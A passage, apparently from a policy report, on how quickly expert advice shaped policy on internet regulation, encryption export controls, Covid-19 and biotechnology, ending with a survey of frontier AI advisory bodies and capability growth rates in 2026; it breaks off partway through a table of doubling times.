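Few advisory bodies in any field have started so quickly. DARPA had the money and needed no new law, and everybody had just seen the same failure. But the centre could only tell people about a flaw, not make them fix it. The committee's other request, for security in the design from the start, got a much weaker response. In 1994 the National Research Council was still asking for it, and warned that protection added later would work less well.

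### Congress closes its technology office

Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to avoid depending on the president's experts. Six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, approved its studies. About 200 staff and contractors wrote some 750 reports over its lifetime. Most left the choice of policy to Congress, an approach Jonathan Birch calls "normatively light". The office published studies of high-speed networks, electronic privacy and information security. By 1989 its analysts had listed fair competition, privacy and security among the questions a national network would raise.

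Republicans won both houses in November 1994 and promised to cut Congress's own budget. The Office of Technology Assessment, which cost about $22 million a year, closed on 29 September 1995. Critics said that it duplicated the work of other bodies and was too slow. They were right about its speed. A full study could take 18 months or more, and at its growth rate around 1990 the internet more than tripled in that time.

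Congress lost a permanent staff who knew both the technology and the lawmakers and could answer quick questions between long reports. The National Academies could still write studies, but they had to find a sponsor and assemble a new committee for each one. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, tried its first technology assessment in 2002 and created a dedicated science and technology team in 2019, more than 23 years after the closure.

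### The Communications Decency Act

The Senate voted for the Communications Decency Act on 14 June 1995, while Congress's Office of Technology Assessment was still open, without waiting to hear from the office's experts. The office's closure therefore can't be blamed for this bad internet law, even though Congress gave it final passage a few months afterward.

Senator James Exon proposed protecting children from pornography by making it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, to send "indecent" material to anyone under 18 or to display "patently offensive" material where they could see it. Senator Patrick Leahy suggested that the Justice Department study the problem first. The Senate chose Exon's text by 84 votes to 16. Twelve days later, Senator Charles Grassley told colleagues that 83.5% of the pictures on the internet were pornographic. The figure came from a student's study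 of certain discussion groups that carried images, not of the internet as a whole. The Supreme Court later noted that lawmakers had added the provisions of the Communications Decency Act after the committee hearings finished or during floor debates.

The American Civil Liberties Union and others sued over the Communications Decency Act on 8 February 1996, the day Clinton signed it. Three federal judges in Philadelphia did much of the technical fact-finding that Congress had skipped. They had the courtroom connected to the internet, watched demonstrations and questioned experts from both sides, including Scott Bradner, a Harvard network engineer who helped to run the Internet Engineering Task Force. The government's expert proposed that publishers label adult pages so that browsers could block them, but no common browser could yet read such labels.

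On 11 June, 124 days after the signing, the judges blocked the main provisions and published 123 findings of fact. They found that a person posting to a discussion group had no reliable way to learn readers' ages, and that perhaps 40% or more of the material online came from outside the United States, beyond the law's practical reach. The Supreme Court agreed in June 1997, relying heavily on these findings.

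Courts are an unusual source of scientific advice. They can test evidence thoroughly, because each side has a reason to attack the other's experts, but they hear a case only after the law exists and cannot write a better one. Their findings also go out of date, and nobody had the job of updating those from the 1990s. When the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to check visitors' ages in June 2025, it observed that the internet had changed greatly since that decade.

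One part of the Act survived, a section added by Representatives Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden and now known as Section 230. Under it, an online service is generally not liable for what its users post, even if it removes some posts. Cox and Wyden were responding to a 1995 New York ruling that treated the online service Prodigy as a publisher because it moderated its message boards. The largest services then had a few million subscribers, but the same protection later covered companies with billions of users.

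### Subjects the advisers missed

Advisers recognized the risk of monopoly. Théry pointed out that Microsoft had a near-monopoly on personal computer software and hoped to extend it. Bangemann's group wanted to break up telephone monopolies and keep media ownership diverse. Kleinrock's second committee worried that a dominant vendor might impose its own standards, or that cable companies would build closed networks.

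The advisers focused mostly on the bottom of the hourglass, the physical networks. The committee expected that an open middle layer would let every kind of service provider flourish, and it did keep network owners from controlling what ran over their wires. But nothing in that design stops one search engine or social network from taking most of the users at the top. Bangemann's group came close to seeing this. It explained that a communication service becomes more attractive as more people join, and that growth can then be dramatic, "as in the case of Internet". The same effect favours whichever company gets big first, but the group concluded only that governments should help new services reach a critical mass of users.

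The advisers anticipated only some of the harms to users. Bangemann's group wrote about privacy, hacking and people who might be left without access, and the EU passed a data protection law in 1995. Théry mentioned that some uses would raise ethical problems and called for public discussion of them. None of the three described a company that makes its money from advertising, decides what millions of people see, and gains when they stay longer. It is hard to fault them for this, because no such company existed in 1994. Google was founded in 1998 and Facebook in 2004.

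Advisers' later silence about large platforms is harder to excuse. According to the European Commission, Google had held more than 90% of the search market in most European countries since 2008. Expert panels for the British government and the Commission recommended new competition rules for large platforms in March and April 2019, about eleven years later. The EU adopted its Digital Markets Act in September 2022, 41 months after its panel's advice, and the UK passed a similar law in May 2024, 62 months after its own panel's advice. The delay before the advice was at least twice as long as the delay between the advice and either law.

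## Why did encryption policy take years to follow scientific advice?

Kleinrock's committees had wanted security built into the internet's design, and encryption was one of the main ways to do that. But in the 1990s, police and intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading messages, so US export rules discouraged companies from putting strong encryption into their products. In May 1996 a committee of the National Research Council advised the government to loosen the rules. The government took 31 months to carry out the committee's clearest recommendation on exports, and 43 months to lift most of the remaining limits.

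### Keys and codes

An encryption program scrambles a message using a mathematical procedure and a key, which is a string of binary digits, or bits. Someone without the key can try every possible one, and each extra bit doubles the number to try. A 56-bit key therefore takes 2^16, or 65,536, times as long to find as a 40-bit key.

The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, a 2001 history of the debate, reports that a 40-bit key was broken in 3.5 hours in January 1997. At the same speed, a 56-bit key would have taken about 26 years to break. But volunteers broke one later that year by pooling thousands of computers, and in 1998 a digital rights group showed that breaking one could cost less than $250,000.

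Until the 1970s, strong encryption belonged almost entirely to governments. Then banks began to need it, and university researchers invented public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. Vermeer describes how the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, tried and failed to get the National Science Foundation to stop funding such research. The NSA had more success in 1979, when it began discussing its concerns openly with academics, who accepted that some research needed a security review.

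US law treated encryption products as munitions, like weapons, and for years the State Department generally allowed exports only with keys of up to 40 bits. Americans could use encryption of any strength at home. But few companies wanted to make separate versions for American and foreign customers, so the export rules also weakened the products Americans could buy.

### What the agencies feared losing

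Police could tap a telephone with a court order, but they would hear only noise if the call was encrypted. When officials warned about this, they most often mentioned terrorists, drug cartels and child pornographers. Intelligence agencies also worried about encryption because they relied on reading foreign governments' messages.

The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) gives an example of what intelligence agencies could lose through disclosure. In 1986 the press reported that the United States had deciphered Libyan messages about a bombing in West Berlin that killed an American soldier. Libya then changed its codes and bought better equipment from a Swiss firm. Cases like this also made the agencies reluctant to explain why they wanted secrecy. Bobby Inman, then deputy director of the Central Intelligence Agency, argued in 1982 that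 the reasons for secrecy were often more sensitive than the technical information it protected.

The National Research Council committee agreed that criminals' use of encryption would seriously impair some investigations and prosecutions. But it objected to treating the question as privacy against security, because encryption also prevents crime. Encryption can stop spies from stealing trade secrets and intruders from breaking into banks or power grids.

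### The Clipper chip

In 1992 the telephone company AT&T announced a device that would encrypt ordinary phone calls. According to *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011), the NSA hurriedly designed an alternative, and AT&T agreed to use it instead. The government announced the alternative, the Clipper chip, on 16 April 1993.

Every chip contained its own permanent key. The government would split a copy of that key in two and give the halves to separate agencies, an arrangement known as key escrow. During a call, the chip encrypted the conversation with a temporary key and sent along a copy of that key, locked with the permanent one. Police would need legal authority for a wiretap to get the two halves from the agencies. They could then combine the halves, unlock the temporary key and decrypt the call.

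The White House's *Public Encryption Management* (1993) stressed that the Clipper chip gave police no new legal powers and that its use was voluntary. The chip also protected better against everyone else, because its 80-bit keys had about 17 million times as many possible values as those of the existing 56-bit standard.

Critics of the Clipper chip asked why a criminal would buy a telephone the government had said it could tap. They also distrusted the chip's algorithm, which the NSA had designed in secret, and disliked having government agencies hold the keys. AT&T was the only company that ever made a complete product with the chip.

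In the spring of 1994, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's own laboratories, found a further problem. A user could keep the strong encryption but make the spare key useless to investigators. NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*, published on 2 June, pointed out that the flaw did not expose anyone's conversations and that exploiting it was too slow for most phone calls. Government researchers had known that a determined user could defeat the feature. NIST correctly added that anyone who wanted to avoid a wiretap would probably just use a different device, but this was also the critics' main objection to the whole scheme.

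The White House had offered outside experts access to the secret algorithm, but the weakness was in the spare-key feature. Blaze found it because the NSA lent him a related device, and the agency let him publish his results.

### Advice that arrived after the policy

Congress asked for an independent study in November 1993, seven months after the Clipper announcement. The Defense Department did not sign the contract until 30 September 1994, and the committee then spent about five months of its 18-month schedule waiting for the last of its security clearances. It reported on 30 May 1996, 37 months after the announcement, and the committee accounted for only about half of that time.

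The government adopted the Clipper system as a voluntary federal standard in February 1994, before the study had started. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Information Security and Privacy in Network Environments* (September 1994) pointed out that the study would come too late to inform the policy. It suggested that Congress could halt further use of key escrow until lawmakers had reviewed the subject, and could set criminal penalties for officials who misused the keys. The office updated its work in 1995, the year Congress closed the office, but the government kept promoting key escrow.

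The National Research Council committee had 16 members under Kenneth Dam, a law professor at the University of Chicago. They included Ann Caracristi, who had retired from the NSA, and Martin Hellman, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography. Dam wrote that he had wondered at first whether such different people could talk to one another, but they agreed on every recommendation.

The committee concluded that widespread private use of encryption was inevitable in the long run. Export controls could slow the spread of products, but not of knowledge. The government should therefore manage the change instead of trying to prevent it. The committee's main recommendations were that:

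- no law should ban any form of encryption within the United States;
- the government should relax export controls in stages but keep some, and allow easy export of products with 56-bit keys;
- it should try key escrow for its own communications but stop promoting it aggressively to everyone else;
- it should give high priority to new technical tools for the police and intelligence agencies.

The committee wanted to keep some export controls to "buy time" for the agencies to adjust. It also suggested a narrow law against using encryption to commit a federal crime. Its position was therefore not simply that of the software companies or the privacy campaigners.

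### Could the public debate do without the secrets?

Defenders of the policy often said that anyone who knew what they knew would agree with them. Thirteen of the committee's 16 members had security clearances and received classified briefings. They concluded that the public could reasonably debate encryption policy without that material.

The committee reasoned that secrets matter most for particular decisions. An official deciding how to treat a certain country needs to know what that country's spies are doing, but someone setting general policy only needs to know that some countries are friendly and others are not, which is no secret. The committee therefore wrote no classified version of its report.

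The committee admitted that it could not tell whether an agency had withheld information, but several members had worked with the agencies before, and nothing in the briefings contradicted their experience. The agencies also had good reason to present their strongest evidence. The public still had to trust 13 people whose conclusions it could not check, but this was easier than trusting the NSA to judge its own policy, particularly as the 13 included a former NSA official.

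Congress provides some evidence on the other side. In 1999 five House committees considered a bill to loosen export controls. The Judiciary, Commerce and International Relations committees approved versions that did so, while the Armed Services and Intelligence committees rewrote the bill to strengthen the president's power to restrict exports. Members of the last two committees see more classified information than most of their colleagues, and it may have persuaded them. But they also oversee the agencies and may have been readier to take the agencies' side. Neither explanation shows that the public lacked the facts it needed, since the agencies had openly described the kinds of harm they feared.

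### How the export rules loosened

| Date | Change | Months after the committee's report |
|---|---|---|
| December 1996 | Companies may export 56-bit products for two years if they commit to adding spare keys | 7 |
| May 1997 | Banks abroad may receive stronger products | 12 |
| December 1998 | Companies may export 56-bit products without spare keys, after one review | 31 |
| January 2000 | Companies may export products of any key length to nearly all non-government customers, after a technical review | 43 |

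The first change followed an executive order that moved commercial encryption off the munitions list and put it under the Commerce Department. This resembled the committee's advice, but officials attached a condition that was close to the opposite. The committee had warned against pushing spare keys on an unwilling market, and officials were now using export licences to do that. They had renamed the idea "key recovery" and let private companies hold the keys.

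The decision lag on 56-bit exports was therefore 31 months. By the time the government allowed them, people had already shown that they could break 56-bit keys. The committee had recommended that length in 1996 because it met most commercial needs "today", and within about a year that was doubtful. The committee had disbanded by then, and no standing committee existed to revise the recommended length.

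The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items*, which took effect on 14 January 2000, relaxed export controls more than the committee had recommended in 1996. The committee wanted companies to export stronger products only to approved firms that would give investigators access on a lawful request. The new rule dropped that condition. It still banned exports to seven countries that the US accused of supporting terrorism, and it required a licence to sell foreign governments anything other than ordinary retail products.

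### Why it took so long

The security agencies had a strong position inside the government. The president could keep the export rules without asking Congress, and the NSA advised on licences. A 1996 executive order also gave the Justice Department a vote on export decisions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, the order exempted encryption from the usual duty to consider whether buyers could get the same goods abroad. Officials could therefore refuse a licence without answering one of the strongest arguments against the policy.

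The FBI wanted to go further. In September 1997 its director, Louis Freeh, told a Senate committee that manufacturers should have to build spare keys into products sold within the United States. Vice President Al Gore said this was the FBI's view, not a change of policy, but a senior official was still arguing for something close to a domestic ban 15 months after the committee had advised against any such ban.

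Foreign competition made the export rules look increasingly futile. A 1997 survey counted 656 encryption products from 29 foreign countries, and a 1999 study found at least 167 foreign products with strong encryption. In 1998 the US company Network Associates had a Swiss firm write its own version of Pretty Good Privacy, a strong encryption program, from a published book, which was legal to export even though the software was not.

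The agencies reasonably replied that a product could exist without being widely used. As late as 2001, the Department of Commerce argued that controls could work well because a small group of companies supplied much of the world's encryption. Vermeer also thinks the controls very likely limited the spread of strong encryption, though determined users could still get it. If so, the controls worked better against people who took whatever security came with their software than against the terrorists and drug cartels that officials talked about. Intelligence agencies may still have gained a lot from several more years of reading ordinary foreign messages, but outsiders cannot measure that gain because it is secret.

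American companies had money at stake, and one estimate put the policy's cost to the US economy at $35 billion to $96 billion by 2002. In March 1998 more than 100 companies and organisations, including Microsoft and the National Rifle Association, formed a coalition against the controls. Soon afterwards, the commerce secretary, William Daley, said the policy was right but its implementation had failed. The 1999 House bill gained 257 co-sponsors, well over half the chamber.

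Courts added to the pressure. Several researchers argued that computer code is speech and that making them get a licence to publish it was censorship. Judges were divided, but in May 1999 a federal appeals court in California ruled against the government. The ruling probably helped shape the part of the new rule that let people put free source code online if they notified the government by email.

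The White House announced its retreat on 16 September 1999, four months after the ruling and 55 days after the five versions of the bill reached the committee that schedules House votes. The ruling and the bill came too close together to separate their effects. Congress never passed the bill, but an administration that expected to lose a vote had good reason to change the rules itself, because it could then choose the terms. That month the White House proposed $80 million over four years for an FBI centre to help investigators deal with encryption, the kind of help the National Research Council committee had asked for in 1996.

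By the time officials followed the committee's advice, the politics had changed much more than the evidence. The committee already knew by 1996 that encryption was spreading abroad, that companies were losing patience and that key escrow was unpopular. Its report gave opponents of the controls an authoritative source to cite, but officials acted on it only when keeping the controls risked a defeat in Congress or the courts.

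Some of the damage outlasted the rules. Engineers had built deliberately weak "export-grade" options into technical standards so that companies could sell products abroad, and these options stayed in use long after 2000. Vermeer links the practice to weaknesses disclosed in 2023 in a radio standard that public safety agencies use in many countries.

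## Which advisory mechanisms kept pace, and which lagged?

| Mechanism | Kind | Advice lag | Decision lag | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE, first wave | Emergency group | About 10 days | Up to 5 days | Lockdown about a week late |
| SAGE, second wave | Emergency group | About a week | 45 days | Four-week lockdown |
| RECOVERY | Drug trial | Under a day, decision included | | Cheap drug in wide use |
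| Swedish Public Health Agency | Standing agency | About 10 months on contact tracing | Almost none on rules, 55 days on testing | Early measures barely slowed the virus |
| Dutch Outbreak Management Team | Emergency group | About 5 months on nursing homes | Often very short | Many deaths in nursing homes |
| US National Academies' rapid letters | Standing committee | Short | Months | Public guidance stayed behind |
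| US recombinant DNA committee (RAC) | Standing committee | About 3 months, decision included | | Rules kept up until gene therapy |
| Gene-editing academies and summits | One-off studies | None, advice came first | 63 months to a Chinese criminal law | Did not prevent the births |
| UK mitochondrial reviews | Regulator with repeated reviews | Four reviews in under 6 years | About 8 months to a vote | Eight babies under licence |
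| EU chief scientific advisers | Standing group | 111 days | 91 months | New crop law in 2026 |
| US bioethics commission | One-off study | 210 days | Nothing fulfilled after 14 months | Little follow-up |
| NSABB, gain-of-function research | Standing committee | 19 months | 19 months | New policy, since replaced |
| NSABB, DNA screening | Standing committee | 30 months | Over 17 years | Enforceable rules from 2027 |
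| US research network committee | One-off study | 8 months | 44 months | Much of the advice became law |
| Bangemann group | One-off study | About 6 months | Weeks | Underrated the internet |
| Internet Engineering Task Force | Open standing body | Almost none, decision included | | Worked until everyone had to switch |
| US Office of Technology Assessment | Technology assessment office | 18 months or more | Left to Congress | Closed in 1995 |
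| US encryption committee | One-off study | 37 months | 31 to 43 months | Export rules loosened by 2000 |

The starting dates are judgements. SAGE's ten days, for example, run from 13 March 2020, when it learned that its data were out of date, to 23 March, when it corrected its estimate of the epidemic's doubling time.

### Late advice and late decisions

Late decisions were more common than late advice. Governments took longer to act than advisers took to advise in seven of the 18 rows, and advisers took longer in five. In one of those five, the UK's mitochondrial reviews, the panels were partly waiting for experiments they had requested. The late decisions also took much longer than the late advice, with four taking 44 months or more.

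In the spring of 2020, by contrast, formal advice came late in the UK, Sweden and the Netherlands, and ministers mostly acted soon after receiving it. The Institute for Government says ministers sometimes waited until the evidence was overwhelming. That fits the autumn of 2020 well but March less well, because SAGE's estimate of the doubling time was too long until the day of the lockdown.

The count also makes advisers look slightly better than they were, because a subject that no adviser raised has no date to enter in the table. For example, the table omits the years in which advisers neglected the power of large internet platforms.

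Lags of very different lengths can look similar when measured in doublings. SAGE's ten-day lag in March covered about three doublings of the epidemic, if infections doubled every three days. Ministers took 45 days in the autumn, which was also about three doublings at the slower rate SAGE estimated. Congress took 44 months to pass its computing act, during which the number of computers on the internet doubled more than four times. The comparison covers only speed, because the growth in infections was a disaster, whereas the advisers wanted more computers connected.

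### Why some bodies kept up

Permanence alone explains little about whether an advisory committee kept pace. The RAC and the NSABB were both standing committees, run by NIH, that advised the US government on risky biology. The RAC helped change its rules about every three months, but the NSABB spent 19 months on one set of recommendations and first saw the bird flu papers after the experiments were finished.

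One difference between the RAC and the NSABB was who set the agenda. Anyone could propose a change to the recombinant DNA rules, and the RAC then had to discuss it in public. The NSABB waited for officials to ask. The Department of Health and Human Services' *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity Charter* (2012) told it to provide advice "as requested". The board also depended on officials to call its meetings. In August 2014 the Lincoln Daily News reported that NIH had called only one meeting since the bird flu dispute, although the charter required two a year. Michael Osterholm, whom NIH had just removed from the board, said that officials had also cancelled three telephone meetings at the last minute. NIH removed 11 of the board's 23 members by email that July, and two of them told Reuters (Begley and Morgan, 2014) that they had received no warning.

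The RAC's history suggests that its procedure mattered too. By Johnson's dates, the first revision of the rules took 19 months, and the quick changes began only after the RAC introduced a procedure for making them. But the first revision was a much bigger job than the later ones, so the procedure can't fully explain why they were faster.

An advisory body's freedom to choose its own questions helps only if the body uses it. Sweden's agency could study any subject but kept outdated advice on contact tracing for months. The House of Lords committee chose its own subjects but did not report on the internet until 1996. The RAC had an advantage over both because outsiders could put a problem on its agenda even if none of its members had noticed it.

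An advisory body is more likely to be right in time if it has its own data. SAGE misjudged the epidemic in March 2020 partly because its figures were up to a week old. The Institute for Government found that departments and public agencies had been unwilling to share health data with the modellers and worried about whether it was legal. By September SAGE had random surveys and proposed a short lockdown, but ministers took more than six weeks to impose one, and it was longer. NIH paid for experiments on the risks of recombinant DNA and, as Talbot describes, published a plan for them in 1979 and updated it in 1981. When the RAC moved on to gene therapy, it depended on researchers to report their patients' reactions, and most of the reports never reached it.

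The power to fund or license research did more to shorten decisions. NIH could make the RAC's advice a condition of its grants, and the UK's fertility regulator could approve or refuse each patient. The academies that advised against gene-edited babies had no such power, so they had to wait for governments to legislate. But power does not speed decisions when the people who hold it disagree with the advice. US officials could have relaxed the encryption rules without Congress, yet they took 43 months to lift most of them.

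Direct access to the decision-maker matters less than it seems. Vallance and Whitty had the same access to the prime minister in March and September 2020, but ministers took up to five days to act the first time and 45 days the second. Access can also distort advice. The chair of the Dutch team attended nearly every crisis meeting, and the team's advice was more certain than its discussions. Some Institute for Government interviewees wondered whether SAGE members had censored their private advice to suit ministers, although the Institute rejected the idea that ministers had "captured" Vallance and Whitty. The RAC had a less personal arrangement. By 1983, Talbot reports, 15 federal agencies had non-voting seats, so the officials who would apply the rules could hear the arguments for them.

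Publication had little to do with speed in these cases. Ministers acted within days in March 2020, when SAGE's minutes were secret, while the encryption committee published its report and then waited years. Publication is more useful for catching mistakes. James Annan could compare Vallance's account with SAGE's estimates only because the government had released the minutes. NIH published the transcripts and letters behind its recombinant DNA rules, and about 600 public libraries could hold the first five volumes. Openness can also expose advisers to abuse. Some of the scientists abused after SAGE's advice was published needed counselling and security advice, according to openDemocracy's *Publishing SAGE advice led to abuse of scientists, Covid inquiry told*.

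### Research on advisory committees

Many governments formed new committees for Covid-19 even though they already had standing ones. In *Bespoke science*, Koppl, Pronin and colleagues (2025) compare Italy, the UK, the US, Poland, Uganda and Sweden, and argue that new committees are easier to control. A government can choose the members, set the remit and dissolve the group when it likes. It especially wants freedom to change course in a crisis, when nobody knows which policies will work. Koppl and colleagues expect governments to keep control by choosing members with similar backgrounds or, if they have to include a wide range of people, by giving them a narrow remit. They class the UK's SAGE as a group whose members have similar backgrounds and a broad remit. Sweden is their exception because it formed no such committee at national level.

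Research elsewhere supports parts of this. *Mobilization of science advice by the Canadian federal government* reports that Canadian departments seeking advice write the terms of reference, help choose the experts and can end a member's participation. *There Is No One Truth* identified six temporary Covid-19 committees in Germany. Biomedical experts made up 68% of the national one, the highest share of the six. According to *Evaluation of science advice during the COVID-19 pandemic in Sweden*, the outside group that Sweden's Public Health Agency eventually appointed included none of the academics who had publicly favoured an approach closer to the World Health Organization's, and nobody took notes at its meetings.

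The theory fits SAGE less well. Two advisers and the secretariat, not ministers, chose its first members, and in September 2020 SAGE proposed a policy that the prime minister did not want. The NSABB shows that officials can control a standing committee by not calling meetings and replacing its members. The rules on who sets the agenda and who can dismiss members probably matter more than whether the committee is permanent.

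Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology, argues that advisers and officials draw the boundary between science and policy as they work, which makes it hard to separate advice lag from decision lag (Jasanoff, in *Expertise and Regulatory Science*). During the pandemic, for example, British modellers were slow to study lockdowns because they did not know whether politicians would accept one, and the Dutch team allowed for the shortage of protective equipment without telling ministers. Both delays count against the advisers in the table, but politicians shared responsibility for the first, and the second began with a supply problem.

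### Living reviews and guidelines

Medical researchers have measured how quickly expert advice can change when a team keeps watching the evidence. Teams that write "living" guidelines search continually for new studies and revise single recommendations as results arrive, without waiting to redo the whole document. Teams update living systematic reviews, which summarize the research on one question, in the same way.

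Australia's Covid-19 treatment guidelines were the fastest of those measured. *The Australian living guidelines for the clinical care of people with COVID-19* (Turner, Elliott and colleagues, 2022) reports that the team published its first version within two weeks, then updated it every week for the five months studied, reaching 66 recommendations. This took about 11 full-time staff, seven expert panels and more than 200 contributors, some of whom were still working until midnight in August. The core team already existed, because it came from the Australian branch of Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. The guidelines reached their 74th version in May 2023, according to *Designing, refining and reflecting on 3 years of daily evidence surveillance*, and updates had stopped by August 2023.

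Cochrane's living reviews of Covid-19 did much worse. De Silva, Turner and McDonald (2025), in *Cochrane's COVID‐19 Living Systematic Reviews*, found that 13 of the 25 had never been updated by June 2023. Among those that had, the median gap between versions was 410 days, still shorter than the three to four years that *Optimizing process and methods for a living systematic review* gives as usual for ordinary Cochrane reviews. But the 16 reviews that De Silva and colleagues checked in detail covered 118 trials and missed another 119 that they could have included. Review authors blamed lost funding, slow editing and fading commitment as the emergency passed. Turner and McDonald had helped to write Cochrane's guidance on living reviews, and the study measured the reviews against the Australian guideline team's list of trials. It was therefore partly comparing the reviews with a project its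 authors knew well, though that would not easily explain the missing trials.

Six of these reviews had promised updates every four to six months, but only one kept to its schedule. Having no revision date is hardly better, since the US guidance on DNA screening went 13 years without a revision. A date probably works only when someone has the responsibility and funding to meet it.

Frequent revision is not always worth the effort. *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* (McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,182 recommendations from NICE, the body that writes clinical guidelines for England. Staff published updates an average of 29 days after deciding that one was needed. The median recommendation lasted 739 days before it was changed or withdrawn, compared with 335 days for recommendations on drugs. *How frequently should “living” guidelines be updated?* (Turner,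 McDonald and colleagues, 2022) reports that when experts on Australia's living stroke guidelines assessed how often to search for new studies, only 5% of their assessments favoured monthly searches. A standing committee could likewise watch a few fast-moving questions closely and check the rest annually.

Doctors sometimes changed treatment before the official advice changed. At US veterans' hospitals, the share of intensive-care admissions treated with hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, fell from 81.5% in late March 2020 to 3.9% by the time NIH changed its guidelines in mid-May, according to *Factors associated with the speed and scope of diffusion of COVID-19 therapeutics*. Prompt guidance could also help. On the day of the RECOVERY trial announcement in June 2020, UK guidelines recommended steroids for patients on oxygen. Närhi, Moonesinghe and colleagues (2022), in *Implementation of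 corticosteroids in treatment of COVID-19*, found that the share of these patients given steroids rose from 27.5% in the week before the announcement to between 75% and 80% the following January. NICE and the World Health Organization published their own recommendations 79 days after the announcement, once researchers had combined the results of several trials.

Medical advice has two advantages that advice on technology rarely has. A trial can show whether a drug works, and doctors can prescribe it right away. In the EU, a trial could not settle whether food made from gene-edited crops should carry a label, and the decision required agreement between governments and Parliament. The medical evidence is therefore more useful for estimating how short an advice lag can be than for predicting how quickly governments will respond.

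### How far to trust the comparison

Some of the eighteen rows are related, so they can't be counted as independent cases. SAGE and the NSABB each appear twice, NIH ran two of the committees, and the National Research Council produced two of the one-off studies. With so few cases and so many possible explanations, it's easy to find an example that fits almost any of them. Even the RAC and the NSABB are hard to compare. They did their main work decades apart, and the RAC dealt mostly with accidents, whereas the NSABB also had to consider deliberate misuse and secret evidence.

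The cases in the table are also famous, mostly because something went wrong or nearly did. Pielke thinks scientific advice generally works well on subjects such as vaccine approval and assessments after disasters, none of which is in the table. The table also omits nearly all of the UK's many standing committees. If most of them revise their advice promptly without attracting attention, the table makes standing committees look slower than they are.

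Hindsight affects the dates from which lags are measured, as well as the verdicts. The NSABB's lag on DNA screening, for example, would be more than four years instead of 30 months if measured from the poliovirus work of 2002. People who know which warning proved right will tend to measure from that warning and forget those that came to nothing.

Most of the cases are British or American, and most of the rest are from wealthy European democracies that held public inquiries. Countries that never publish their advice leave few dates to compare. The table's only entry for China, for example, is a law, with no record of what advisers told the government. Koppl and colleagues included Poland and Uganda, but they chose mostly countries that had formed new committees, and they acknowledge that their method is weak at establishing causes. A fairer test would be to pick committees at random from official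 registers and record how long each took to revise its advice after important new findings.

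## What do these cases imply for advice on frontier AI risk?

Governments set up advisers on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, before most of the feared harms had appeared. They were much slower to do so for encryption and the internet. But private companies build these models and largely decide what outsiders may see, so even permanent, expert advisers who work quickly can learn of a danger months late.

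### Who advises governments in late 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models itself. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), it grew out of a 2023 meeting between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak announced the institute that November, and it is now part of the science department. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit its tests of unreleased models with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, but point out that it has no legal power to make a company share a model. AISI advises ministers and publishes its research as it goes. Its first public analysis of trends, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, came out about two years after testing began.

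The US counterpart started in 2023 at NIST, the government's standards agency. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of every kind. The center's first testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, signed in 2024, were also voluntary.

The International AI Safety Report is closer to an academy study. About 30 governments backed it after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. It summarises published research and includes no testing of its own. Full editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026, with two shorter updates in autumn 2025.

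Bengio also co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members the General Assembly appointed. The press release for the panel's first brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), describes a yearly report with shorter briefs on emerging issues and says the UN does not review or approve the findings. Having a chair in common may help the two reports agree, but it also makes their agreement weaker evidence that both are right.

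The EU has more legal power. Its AI Act provides for a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts, who can send the European Commission a "qualified alert" if they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The Commission may then demand documents, test the model and, since August 2026, fine the developer.

In the United States, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026 that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president praised the approach as working with companies instead of regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The signatories, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, have until 31 December to hire outside auditors. *White House says AI labs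 will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan 2026) adds that control standards and board reviews are due in January. The auditors may see more than any government tester, but the companies will hire them.

| Adviser | What it can see | How often it reports | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Public models, and unreleased ones that companies share | No fixed timetable | Ministers and the public |
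| US centre | Much the same | No fixed timetable | Its department and the public |
| International AI Safety Report | Published research | About yearly, with shorter updates | Governments and the public |
| UN panel | Mainly published evidence | Yearly, with briefs between | UN member states and the public |
| EU scientific panel | Published evidence, plus documents the Commission can demand | Alerts at any time | European Commission |
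| Auditors under the US accord | Companies' internal controls | Not started | The companies that hire them |

### How far AI moves during a study

METR, a US non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks a model can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person. In March 2025 it found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Newer estimates of the doubling time are mostly shorter. The UN panel put it at four to seven months for task complexity (The Express Tribune, *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*, 2026). For hacking and other cyber tasks, AISI first estimated eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was under five, and the strongest models since then have improved faster still (Woollacott, *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, 2026).

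The newest estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. If the earlier doubling time was four months, the new one would be two.

The table applies the growth formula, 2^(D/T), to a three-month update and a twelve-month study.

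| Doubling time | Where the figure comes from | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | Epoch AI, for the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| 8 months | AISI's earlier estimate for cyber tasks | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| 7 months | Slow end of the UN panel's range | 1.3 | 3.3 |
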